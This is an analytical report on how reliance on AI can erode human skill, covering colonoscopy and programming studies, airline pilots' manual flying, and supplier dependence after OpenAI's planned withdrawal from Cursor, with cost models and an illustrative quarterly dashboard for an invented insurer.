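Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp (any growth on the bowel lining) of at least 5 millimetres, rather than how often they found an adenoma.

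| Share of examinations with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's unaided detection changed significantly. For the experienced doctors, a simple calculation gives a range from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 3, so a moderate loss is still possible. These doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, possibly because they paid little attention to it, in which case they would have had little reason to lose skill.

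Pedersen and colleagues point out that they measured unaided detection after the AI had gone, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, so the Polish fall may reflect a temporary effect. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), makes this explanation less convincing. It examined a centre that had AI in half its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023. Like the Polish doctors, those at the centre used AI for some patients and not others, but their unaided detection did not decline. However, doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss caused by AI.

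*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. None of the three studies randomly assigned some doctors to use AI for several months and others to work without it. Such a trial would be much more informative than another before-and-after study.

### How good results with AI can hide a fall

If the manager of the Polish centres had compared days with and without AI in March 2022, AI would have seemed to add about 3 percentage points to the detection rate, which was 25.3% with it and 22.4% without. The manager would have needed the rate from before AI was introduced to see that both were lower than what the doctors had once achieved alone. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some randomised trials overstate the benefit of AI in the same way, because their doctors examine the control patients after getting used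 to AI.

A good AI can hide a loss of skill almost completely. Suppose 400 of 1,000 patients have an adenoma. Doctors working alone find 280 of them, and the AI marks 85% of those the doctors overlook. Together they find 382. If the doctors' skill later declines so that they find only 220 alone, the AI marks 153 of the remaining 180, and together they still find 373. Unaided detection has fallen from 28% to 22%, but assisted detection only from 38.2% to 37.3%. If the AI marks the same share of whatever the doctors overlook, and they act on every correct mark, then:

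- Fall in assisted detection = fall in unaided detection × share of overlooked adenomas that the AI also misses

In the example, that is 6 points × 15%, or 0.9 points, a change so small that a hospital would probably dismiss it as noise. The more accurate the AI is, the less the results doctors get with it show about what they could do alone.

The loss would become visible when the AI failed. Catherine Menon of the University of Hertfordshire, another expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, gave cyber-attacks as an example. In this illustration, doctors without the AI would now miss 180 adenomas per 1,000 patients instead of 120. A hospital can learn this in advance only if it separately measures how well doctors perform without the AI.

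### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

The Polish doctors had learned to find adenomas long before they had AI, but a doctor who trains with AI from the start may never learn to do it alone. A before-and-after comparison can't detect this, because the doctor has no earlier unaided performance. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a similar limitation in data on how people use AI, which show the use of existing skills much better than the formation of new ones.

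A team's unaided performance can therefore decline even though no one on it has lost skill. Suppose 15 experienced doctors have an unaided detection rate of 30% and five newer ones a rate of 20%. If each does the same number of examinations, the team's average is 27.5%. If five experienced doctors retire and the hospital replaces them with doctors whose rate is also 20%, the average falls to 25%. The hospital needs to change how it trains new doctors, because more practice for the experienced ones wouldn't solve this problem.

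Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether programmers learn less when they use AI. They recruited 52 people who programmed in Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a set of tools that helps a program do several things at once. They randomly chose half to receive an AI assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution on request. All participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio and could search the web. Participants then took a quiz without AI on what they had learned.

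The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works and where Shen was a fellow. The paper also reports the gap as 4.15 out of 27 points, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Either way, the gap is large, at 0.74 standard deviations. If scores followed a bell curve, about 77% of the people without AI would have scored above the average of those with it. With only 52 participants, the true gap could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations.

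Participants with AI were not significantly faster on average, but all of them finished both tasks, while four of the 26 without it did not. The gap between the two groups was largest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people also need to check an AI's work. Participants without AI typically ran into three errors instead of one, and Shen and Tamkin think these participants learned by fixing them.

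The quiz results varied greatly with how people used the AI. From screen recordings, the researchers identified six patterns:

| Use of the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then left the coding to it | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
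| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People in the last three groups scored about as well as those without AI. The participants chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been more interested or more capable. The 86% comes from only two people. Telling everyone to ask for explanations therefore might not close the gap, but an employer could test this by giving the instruction to a random half of its new staff.

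The experiment lasted about an hour, while skills at work develop over months or years. Participants received a flat fee and had no need to use Trio again. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with newer coding agents, which need less human involvement than a chat assistant, but they didn't test any.

The evidence from colonoscopy is less discouraging. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who trained with AI later did better independent work than those who trained conventionally, but the study compared only six doctors. In the Norwegian study, the less experienced doctors did not get worse after using AI. But they might have been expected to improve, since their last phase began well over a year after their first. The study had no comparison group of similar doctors who never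 used AI, so we can't tell whether AI slowed their learning.

### What a hospital could measure

The cheapest step is to record doctors' detection rates for several months before introducing AI. A hospital can't reconstruct these figures later, and many hospitals already collect most of the data. Norway's national registry tracks detection of polyps of at least 5 millimetres because this requires no laboratory result, although doctors estimate the size by eye and may overestimate it.

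After introducing the AI, the hospital could turn it off on a few randomly chosen days each month. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing performance separately with and without AI, and practicing regularly without it. The hospital should also record each patient's age, sex and reason for the examination, and how long the doctor inspected the bowel, because critics of the Polish study most needed this information. The results would be more reliable for the whole department than for any one doctor, whose rate could change by 12 points through chance alone with 100 unaided examinations before and 100 after.

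The hospital needs to compare trainees with a fixed standard or with people who trained without AI. It could have the trainees look for adenomas in recorded examinations, which puts no patient at risk but doesn't test how well they handle the camera. It also has to make sure the AI is off. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After explicit warnings, about 25% still did.

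### What a hospital may withhold from patients

Measuring how well doctors examine real patients without AI means that some patients go without it. Whether this harms them is disputed. In a Danish trial, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, doctors found adenomas in 59.1% of patients when they used AI and in 46.6% when they did not. ReachMD reports that AI brought no significant improvement in a German trial with 914 patients. The gain was significant only among experienced doctors in the Danish trial, but only among less experienced ones in a Norwegian trial.

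Detection matters because it helps prevent cancer, but the evidence on cancer rates is weaker. HMP Global Learning Network reports a conference study in which 0.11% of patients developed bowel cancer between 6 and 36 months after a colonoscopy in the AI era, compared with 0.21% before it. If AI caused the whole difference, leaving it off for 1,000 patients would result in about one more cancer in that period. But the study compared different years, and other improvements in care may have contributed.

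Patients in the Polish trial were not asked for consent, partly because colonoscopy with and without AI were both routine care. As long as both remain routine and trial results continue to conflict, a hospital can reasonably leave the AI off on a limited number of days to check its doctors' skills. It should still tell patients and let them choose an examination with AI. If its own results start to show that patients do clearly worse without AI, it should stop doing this and check skills with recorded examinations instead.

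Trainees are a harder case, because they need practice without AI but their patients may benefit most from it. An experienced colleague could watch the screen while the trainee works without AI. Alternatively, the trainee could inspect each section of the bowel first without AI and then with it, so that the patient still gets its help. This makes the examination longer, and a trainee who expects a second look may be less careful during the first.

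## Airline pilots and the upkeep of manual flying

Airlines have asked for decades whether pilots can still fly without autopilot, a question hospitals have only recently started to ask about doctors and AI. Pilots must meet rules on recent practice and pass simulator tests, and airlines record everyday flights. Even so, in 2016 the US Federal Aviation Administration could not say how often airline pilots flew by hand.

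### What the automation does

In a modern airliner, a system called the flight director calculates how to steer and displays this to the pilot. The autopilot moves the controls, and the autothrottle sets the engine power. A flight management computer follows the route the pilots enter, and an alerting system monitors for instrument failures. Officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, estimate that pilots use automation 90% of the time, but no industry-wide analysis confirms this, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016).

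Pilots must take over when a system fails or something unexpected happens. In July 2013 Asiana Airlines flight 214 crashed short of the runway in San Francisco. Investigators found that the crew had not properly understood the automation and had let the aircraft become too slow. An airliner has to keep flying when its autopilot fails, so pilots need to have manual flying skills beforehand.

### Which skills lasted

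Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but were much worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of their position. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) looked for the same pattern in pilots who fly regularly but leave most of the work to automation. They tested 16 American airline pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours each, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator.

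The pilots could still handle the aircraft mostly well. During arrivals, they missed 8% of assigned speeds by more than 10 knots with full automation, 23% with the autopilot off, and 15% with both the autopilot and the flight director off. These differences could be due to chance. Pilots had more trouble when they broke off a landing and climbed away, and in one of the hand-flown conditions they missed 38% of assigned speeds.

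The pilots did worse when they had to navigate by radio beacons without the flight management computer. All 16 had trained to do this, but none still practised it, and only one made no errors. Nearly all could find a beacon and fly to it, but many lost track of what came next. Four failed to make a descent that they had just read aloud from the chart, three went below the minimum altitude, and seven were off by two nautical miles or more in judging where to give up the landing.

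The researchers also introduced three instrument faults and secretly disabled the warnings that would normally report them:

| Faulty instrument | Noticed a problem | Checked other instruments | Identified the fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
| All airspeed indicators | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 triggered the stall warning |

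Almost every pilot noticed something was wrong, but many kept following the faulty instrument. Pilots who said they had practised handling puzzling instrument readings in airline training did no better than the others. Casner told Inside Science that flying without the automation means building and updating a mental picture of the flight, which he called "flat-out intellectual work".

The study tested each pilot only once, so it can't show how much skill anyone had lost. The copilot worked for the researchers and did not point out mistakes. A colleague on a real flight would have done so, and some of the errors would probably not have lasted long.

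Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep their mental skills if they actively follow what the automation does. Roughly every two minutes, the researchers asked 16 pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56), but with so small a sample the true correlation could plausibly be anything from about 0.1 to 0.8. Inattentive pilots may also do badly on the day of a test without having lost any skill. A company should therefore not assume that employees who watch an AI work are getting useful practice.

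Later evidence suggests that even hand-flying skills are less secure than they had seemed. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann of 126 randomly selected airline pilots. In that study, recent practice was a better predictor than total flying experience of how well pilots flew a precise approach by hand. Casner's tolerances of 10 knots and 300 feet may have been too wide to detect a loss of precision.

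### Five indicators and what they miss

The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General selected nine airlines at random and found that only two analysed data on how much their pilots used the autopilot. A simple count of manual flying would combine flying with the flight director on and flying with it off. When it is on, a pilot only has to steer as the display indicates, which Casner and colleagues think is probably too little to keep instrument scanning sharp. Eleven of the 16 pilots they studied at least sometimes practised this way, but only two also turned off the flight director.

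Recent experience is easier to check. An American airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. A pilot can satisfy this rule while turning on the autopilot soon after every take-off. The pilots in Casner's study had flown an average of 623 hours in the past year, but little of that was without automation.

Simulator checks measure performance directly, but the FAA let pilots use varying levels of automation in them. One examiner told the auditors that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" to avoid mistakes. Airlines also tend to rehearse the same scripted emergencies, and a 2013 NASA study found that what pilots learn this way may not carry over to unexpected ones. A company that tests its staff on AI errors should vary the errors and not announce when they will occur.

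Flight-data monitoring uses recordings from everyday flights, which can show when pilots turned off the autopilot and how far they strayed from the assigned speed or altitude. However, pilots are likely to choose easy conditions for flying by hand, so the results may look better than they would in an emergency. The recordings also can't show whether a pilot could have navigated without the computer, because on most flights the computer is on.

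Pilots' own ratings are the weakest of the five. In a 2010 Flight Safety Foundation study of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80% said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. Their average scores on manual manoeuvres ranged from 2.4 to 3.2, below the FAA standard of 4. The study attributed this partly to pilots overestimating their skill.

If a company could track only one of these indicators, it should choose an unannounced test without the AI, because only that shows how staff handle difficult cases on their own. Records of unaided work would help explain changes in the scores.

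### What the FAA knew and what it required

In January 2013, the FAA encouraged airlines to give pilots more opportunities to fly by hand. Three years later, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General reported that the FAA had not determined whether airlines had done so. Two of the nine airlines in the report discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One restricted it to "low-threat" environments, but its managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in them.

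The auditors also examined how well pilots monitor the automation. FAA inspectors said they did not know how to assess this beyond listening to what pilots call out during a flight. The auditors recommended that the FAA define measures of monitoring and set standards for judging whether pilots get enough training in manual flying. The FAA agreed to describe pilots' monitoring duties but declined to base training on metrics. On manual flying, it cited a training rule it had issued in 2013. The auditors replied that the FAA had not explained how it knew the rule would be enough, and left both recommendations open.

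Airlines had until 2019 to comply with that rule. It requires simulator training in stalls, loss of control, slow flight, bounced landings and unreliable airspeed, as well as training and tests in hand-flown arrivals and departures. The training covers the airspeed fault that troubled nearly all of Casner's pilots, but no exercise specifically covers navigation without the flight management computer.

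Gan and Gan describe a more demanding minimum set by American nuclear regulators. To keep active status, a reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before returning, and every operator takes an annual test. A company could copy this combination of regular practice, testing and supervised return, but would first have to decide how much practice is worth paying for.

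### How much practice to buy

Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model a firm whose AI outperforms a worker when it functions but sometimes fails. When the AI fails, the firm gets only what the worker can produce alone. Over two periods, the firm chooses how much of the work to route through the worker. More work for the worker lowers output today but preserves skill for later. The share needed to keep the worker's skill steady is:

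- Share of work = erosion rate ÷ (erosion rate + learning rate × AI failure rate)

In one of the paper's examples, the erosion rate is 0.3 and the learning rate is 0.5. If the AI fails 45% of the time, the worker must take part in 57% of the work to keep the same level of skill. That share rises to 92% if the AI fails 5% of the time, because in the model, people learn partly by dealing with failures. This assumption fits pilots less well, since they can practise very rare failures in simulators.

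The firm pays for practice only if the expected benefit during future failures exceeds the output it loses now plus the higher wages it must pay skilled workers later. If the other figures in the same example are unchanged, the firm stops all practice once it expects the AI to fail less than about 10% of the time. This threshold is of little use for aviation, because the model includes only lost output, not deaths or lawsuits.

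When staff can leave, another employer may benefit from the practice a company provides, so companies invest less in practice if workers care little about the skills a job builds. In one example with two identical companies, the one that provides no practice earns slightly more than its rival (7.73 versus 7.47 per worker) because it later employs people whose skills the rival paid for. A company's staff may therefore perform well unaided because another company trained them.

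Gan and Gan model people who look for errors with the help of an automated checker. The chance of catching an error depends on the total evidence available, while skill has to be renewed:

- Total evidence = what people without special training can see + what staff skill adds + what the checker adds
- Next period's skill = the part of today's skill that survives + new practice and training

The organisation chooses the practice and training that minimise their cost plus the expected harm from missed errors. In the paper's example, the checker is unavailable 20% of the time and staff lose 15% of their skill each period unless they renew it. The results differ greatly with the quality of the checker:

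| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught 10 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

Over a long history, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest. During interruptions, however, the organisation with the best checker misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0% for the other. All these figures come from assumed parameters. The closest evidence from real work that the paper cites is the Polish colonoscopy study.

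The models give different results when the AI gets better without becoming more reliable. In Singh and colleagues' model, a firm whose workers can't leave still gives them the same amount of practice, because their skill matters only when the AI fails. In Gan and Gan's model, skilled staff also catch errors while the AI checker is working, so a better checker makes their skill less valuable. Which model fits a company depends on whether its staff can improve on the results of a working AI, as a minority of the bail judges did.

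A board could also set a minimum share of errors that staff must be able to catch without the checker. In Gan and Gan's example, a minimum of half adds nothing to the cost with the two weaker checkers and about 15% with the best. Such a minimum matters most when others bear the harm. If an organisation with the middle checker bore only 30% of the harm from errors, its staff would catch 23% of errors when the checker first failed, instead of 50%.

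A promise to retrain staff after a failure is not enough to maintain a minimum skill level. If staff lose 10% of their skill each month and new training takes four months to help, they must start about 37% above the required level (1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1.37). Accepting more false alarms is a less demanding emergency measure. If the organisation with the best checker accepted false alarms on 20% of sound cases instead of 5%, its staff would catch 50.6% of errors at the start of an interruption instead of 21.5%, but they would also delay much more sound work.

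### When to let a skill go

Gan and Gan accept that the human reserve can be small or even zero if a company has another good checker, can safely delay the work, or can get expert help in time. Paying for practice would then be wasteful. Suppose an insurer would spend $40,000 a year to keep its staff able to assess claims without AI. It expects a 10% chance each year of an outage affecting 2,000 claims. Practice would cut errors on those claims from 20% to 10%, and each error costs $500:

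- Expected annual benefit = 10% × 2,000 claims × 10 percentage points × $500 = $10,000

The insurer should not pay for this practice solely to prepare for outages unless the chance of an outage is above 40%. The practice would be worth even less if claims could wait until the AI was working again. But if the practice also helped staff catch 80 more of the AI's mistakes each year during normal work, that would add $40,000 to its value and make it worthwhile. The case for letting a skill lapse is therefore strongest when staff rarely improve on the AI's decisions even while their skills are current.

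The calculation's accuracy depends on the estimate of the outage risk, and a company that has never had a long outage has little basis for making one. The calculation also ignores how hard the decision may be to reverse. Gan and Gan's organisation recovers because it starts rebuilding skill at once, but a company whose experienced staff have left may have nobody to teach the others.

A company can also give up part of a skill. If an aircraft had a second, independent computer that could navigate when the first failed, pilots would have less reason to practise with radio beacons, but they would still need to recognise a faulty altimeter. Similarly, a payroll clerk may not need to calculate holiday pay by hand if another program can do it, but she still needs to notice when a payslip is obviously wrong.

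## Cursor and the withdrawal of an AI supplier

A company whose staff can no longer do the work unaided has little to fall back on if its AI supplier leaves. A supplier may leave for reasons unrelated to how well the AI works. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it intended to stop providing its models to Cursor, a tool that software developers use to write code with AI, because SpaceX had just bought Cursor and OpenAI did not trust the new owner.

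### The notice and the reversal

Cursor became popular partly because developers could choose among models from competing companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February, wanted a coding product to compete with those two companies and others. SpaceX agreed in June to buy Cursor for $60 billion and completed the purchase on 14 August.

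OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service. It said that Twitter had broken its contract after Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI are now both part of SpaceX. OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after a change in Cursor's ownership (a "change of control"). OpenAI proposed a cut-off of 12 November, which it described as the maximum notice the contract allowed, and said it would supply no future models in the meantime, including its forthcoming Astra. These terms are known only from OpenAI's description.

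OpenAI also sells Codex, a coding product that competes with Cursor. The market research firm IDC argues in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that the withdrawal turned access to models into "a competitive instrument". OpenAI may well have had both motives.

Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, replied that OpenAI's models served about 5% of user traffic and that the two companies were talking. He added that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure for our business", according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). Musk wrote that he "couldn't care less". Business Today's *OpenAI vs Elon Musk* (2026) reports that, within hours, Anthropic said it would add computing capacity for its Claude models on Cursor. The 5% is an average, so every customer could have used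 OpenAI for one request in twenty, or one customer in twenty could have used nothing else.

OpenAI told Cursor's customers that they could connect their own OpenAI account, or an account with a cloud company that sells OpenAI's models, such as Amazon or Microsoft. This would work for chat and for AI agents on the developer's own computer, but not for autocomplete, agents running in the cloud or automated tasks. Customers could also install Codex inside Cursor. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) pointed out that many could switch to another model. The press coverage describes these options in detail but gives little idea of how many customers used them.

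On 12 November OpenAI extended access instead of ending it and set no new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the tool Grok Build. The tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*. The agreement strengthens protections on how customers may use the models and their output, but neither company disclosed the financial terms, Reuters reports in *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*.

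A customer that ignored the notice therefore lost little except about three months of access to new OpenAI models through Cursor. Ignoring it was still risky, because nobody outside the two companies could have known in August that they would settle.

### 120 days of work and 76 days of notice

The 76 days between 28 August and 12 November were enough for some customers and not for others:

- Days short = days needed to switch − days of notice

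Suppose a software firm uses an OpenAI model in Cursor to check every change to its payment system. To move this work to another supplier, it has to complete these steps one after another:

| Step | Days |
|---|---|
| Choose a substitute and agree a contract | 45 |
| Check security and data protection | 25 |
| Adapt instructions and software connections | 30 |
| Test on past work and train staff | 20 |
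| Total | 120 |

The firm is 44 days short. If it had approved a second supplier in advance, the first two steps would already be done, and it could switch in 50 days with 26 to spare.

The firm could also have started earlier. To finish by 12 November, it had to begin by 15 July, which was six weeks before OpenAI gave notice but about a month after SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor. The Indian Express reports that the purchase had already raised concerns that OpenAI and Anthropic would pull their models. A board should therefore hear about a change of ownership at a critical supplier when the buyer announces it.

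Notice periods vary widely, even at one supplier. On 11 June 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-5 and several other models on 11 December, giving customers 183 days' notice. That is in line with its usual six months for generally available models, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). The same firm would have had 63 days to spare. A company that has checked only the normal retirement period may not know that a much shorter one applies after a takeover.

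### Suspensions and silent updates

Sometimes a supplier can't give any notice before withdrawing a model. *SpaceX's $60B Cursor Acquisition, Copilot Cowork Goes Live* (Ambient Advantage, 2026) reports that US government action in June 2026 halted Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's best model, in the middle of its launch. This newsletter for business leaders is a weak source for the details, but the suspension is relevant because it did not start with a supplier's commercial decision, and a contractual notice period is of little use against a government order. A company that had just moved its work to the new model would have been much better off if it had kept the old one running for a few weeks.

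Supply can also change while the service keeps running. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) explains that from 1 December 2026, Google sends requests for two of its Gemini 2.5 models to newer ones. The customer's software keeps working, but the answers, speed and cost change. A claims system could begin refusing different claims that day without anyone at the insurer having made a decision. By contrast, after OpenAI shuts down a model, requests for it return an error, which stops the work but gets noticed.

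Erpenbach argues in *Board Oversight of AI* that ordinary controls can miss such changes, because a system may keep its approval and its place on the risk register while its role changes. A supplier's update can change that role, and so can staff, if they start ranking job applicants with a tool meant to summarise their applications, or if they defer to a system that was only supposed to advise them.

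Erpenbach proposes a "functional continuity review", a periodic check that the system still shapes the same decision, carries the same risk and falls under the same duty as when the company approved it. Boards would treat significant updates, changes of supplier and new connections to other software as possible reasons to reopen the approval. At each review, they would ask what the system does now and who relies on it, and record whether its role still matches the one approved.

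The argument is persuasive, but Erpenbach gives no evidence of how often approvals go out of date and doesn't define which updates are significant. A company that reopened every approval after every update would have little time for other work. It could instead keep a fixed set of, say, 300 past cases with known answers, run the system on them every week, and reopen the approval if the number of errors rises by more than an agreed amount. This would detect a supplier's update, but the company would still have to ask staff whether they have begun using the system for something else.

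### Five indicators of dependence

The first indicator is the share of critical processes that rely on one supplier. A process is critical if its interruption would seriously harm customers or the company within days. Suppose a company has 20 such processes. Eight use one supplier's model directly, and five more run on purchased software that uses the same model. The share is 40% if the company counts only its own contracts and 65% if it counts every process that would stop without the model. To find the indirect cases, management has to ask its software vendors which models they use. Cursor's customers were indirectly dependent in this way, since they relied on a contract between two other companies.

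The board should also see the date and result of the last exit test. Before November, a Cursor customer could have turned off OpenAI's models for one team for a week and found that connecting the firm's own account restored chat but not autocomplete. A test goes out of date when either the current model or the substitute changes. A company that had rehearsed a move to GPT-5 mini in May 2026 would have learned in June that its substitute was due to be withdrawn. According to TecAdmin, OpenAI's recommended replacement costs four times as much for the text a customer sends and 2.5 times as much for the model's answers. It also doesn't accept one of the old settings, so some software would need changes.

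Quality lost on the substitute is the difference in results when both systems handle the same cases. If the current system is right 95% of the time and the substitute 91%, errors rise from 500 to 900 in 10,000 cases. A small test can miss this difference. With 200 cases, the company would expect about 10 errors from the current system and 18 from the substitute, a gap that chance could produce. The first test may also overstate the lasting loss because staff have spent months adapting their instructions to the current system.

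If no substitute is ready, staff have to do the work themselves. The number of trained staff is a poor measure of whether they could keep up. For example, an insurer might handle 2,000 claims a week with AI and have 12 employees who recently passed a test of assessing claims without it. If each can assess 60 claims a week, together they can handle 720, or 36% of the normal volume. The insurer therefore has to decide in advance which claims to handle first.

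The last indicator counts supplier changes that took effect without a fresh review, including new models, owners and contract terms. A count of zero is reassuring only if the company reads its suppliers' notices or runs test cases, because otherwise it won't find the changes.

### Several suppliers and one model

A company may have contracts with OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon and still use only one model, because the two cloud companies resell OpenAI's. The extra contracts can still help. In the Cursor dispute, OpenAI objected to SpaceX and not to the developers, who could have used the same models through their own cloud accounts. Cloud companies may also set their own retirement dates for models, as Amazon and Google do for Claude. But if the model gets worse, or a government orders its withdrawal, all three contracts are likely to fail together.

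Different models can also run on the same cloud. Suppose each of two suppliers is unavailable 2% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, both are down together 0.04% of the time (2% × 2%), or about 3.5 hours a year. If a shared cloud causes half of each supplier's downtime, both are down together about 1% of the time, or 88 hours a year, which is about 25 times as long.

Such connections may be hard to see. A Cursor customer that chose Claude in response to OpenAI's notice would still have used an editor that SpaceX owned. It might also have depended on SpaceX for the model, because Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for data centres, according to a TechCrunch report that Clubic cites. Counting suppliers would not reveal this dependence, so a board should ask which critical processes would stop if a particular model, cloud or owner became unavailable.

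### What European law requires

Since September 2025, EU rules have let cloud customers switch supplier on two months' notice, and from January 2027 the old supplier will not be allowed to charge for the move. It is unclear whether the rules cover access to AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that they were written for customers who choose to leave and do not protect those whose supplier withdraws.

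That claim is too strong for financial firms. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial companies, with lighter duties for the smallest. It regulates their use of information technology in general, but its definition of a technology service includes most AI models that a supplier provides online.

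Firms must keep a register of all their contracts for such services and mark those that support critical or important functions. Before they sign a contract for one of these functions, they must assess whether they could easily replace the supplier and whether they already depend on it or on closely connected suppliers. They must also consider the risks of long chains of subcontractors. A bank that counted OpenAI and a reseller of OpenAI's models as two independent suppliers would underestimate its dependence on OpenAI.

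For critical or important functions, DORA requires firms to document an exit plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. The contract must include a transition period in which the supplier continues the service while the firm moves to another supplier or brings the work in-house. Most firms must also test their business continuity plans at least once a year. DORA doesn't set the length of the transition or limit how much quality a firm may lose, so a bank has to measure how long it needs to switch before it can negotiate a suitable period. A bank that uses Cursor can put a transition period in its contract with Cursor, but that contract doesn't bind OpenAI.

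The board, which DORA calls the management body, is ultimately responsible for managing these risks. It must approve and periodically review the firm's policy on technology suppliers, and set up reporting that informs it of the contracts, planned material changes to them, and the possible effects on critical functions. Directors must also keep their knowledge up to date, including through regular training. Of the five indicators, DORA comes closest to requiring the first two and the count of supplier changes.

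### The cost of keeping a second supplier ready

The software firm from the earlier example needs 120 days to switch, or 50 if it has already approved a second supplier. Suppose each day without the AI costs it $5,000 in delays and extra work, and keeping the second supplier ready costs $30,000 a year for contracts, security checks and an annual exit test. The last column shows how likely a withdrawal has to be in any one year for this to pay:

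| Notice | Days short, unprepared | Days short, prepared | Loss avoided | Break-even chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 183 days | 0 | 0 | $0 | Never pays |
| 76 days | 44 | 0 | $220,000 | 14% |
| None | 120 | 50 | $350,000 | 9% |

A firm that expects six months' notice should not pay for a second supplier. If it expects less notice, the decision depends on the probability of withdrawal, which nobody knows well, although a pending takeover of the supplier is a good reason to raise the estimate. Negotiating a longer notice period can be cheaper. With 120 days' notice, the firm would avoid the whole $220,000 loss without a second supplier, but this would not protect it against a government suspension. A small customer may also have no power to negotiate.

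The $30,000 doesn't account for all the added risk and work. A second supplier may receive confidential data, and the company has to check its updates as well. A standby supplier also becomes less useful over time, as models change and staff forget how to work with it. The company can prevent this by regularly sending it some real work. If the standby supplier handles 5% of 10,000 cases and makes errors in 9% of them instead of 5%, the company accepts 20 extra errors but can continuously measure what it would lose by switching. That may be worthwhile for a process that can't stop. If the process can wait a few weeks, as drafting marketing letters can, accepting the interruption is better.

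## A worked quarterly report for one AI deployment

The page below uses made-up figures for an invented insurer whose AI recommends paying or refusing small dental claims. In one quarter the AI made 10,000 recommendations, and a team of 25 assessors accepted or changed each one. Like Team A in the first example, they overrode 300 recommendations and were right to do so in 200 cases. That example gave the number of wrong recommendations as 500, but a real insurer has to estimate it.

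### The page

| Line | This quarter | Last quarter | 95% range, this quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per claim | $12.00 | $11.80 | full count |
| AI accuracy | 95.1% | 95.7% | 93.0% to 96.3% |
| Override precision | 67% (200 of 300) | 66% (190 of 290) | full count |
| Error catch rate | 41% | 44% | 29% to 54% |
| Net change in errors from overrides | −100 | −90 | full count |
| Planted errors caught | 45% (27 of 60) | 48% (29 of 60) | 33% to 58% |
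| Missed escalations among accepted recommendations | 1.5% (6 of 400) | 1.3% (5 of 400) | 0.7% to 3.2% |
| Escalations answered within a working day | 92% | 94% | full count |
| Unaided accuracy | 80% | 84% | 76% to 83% |
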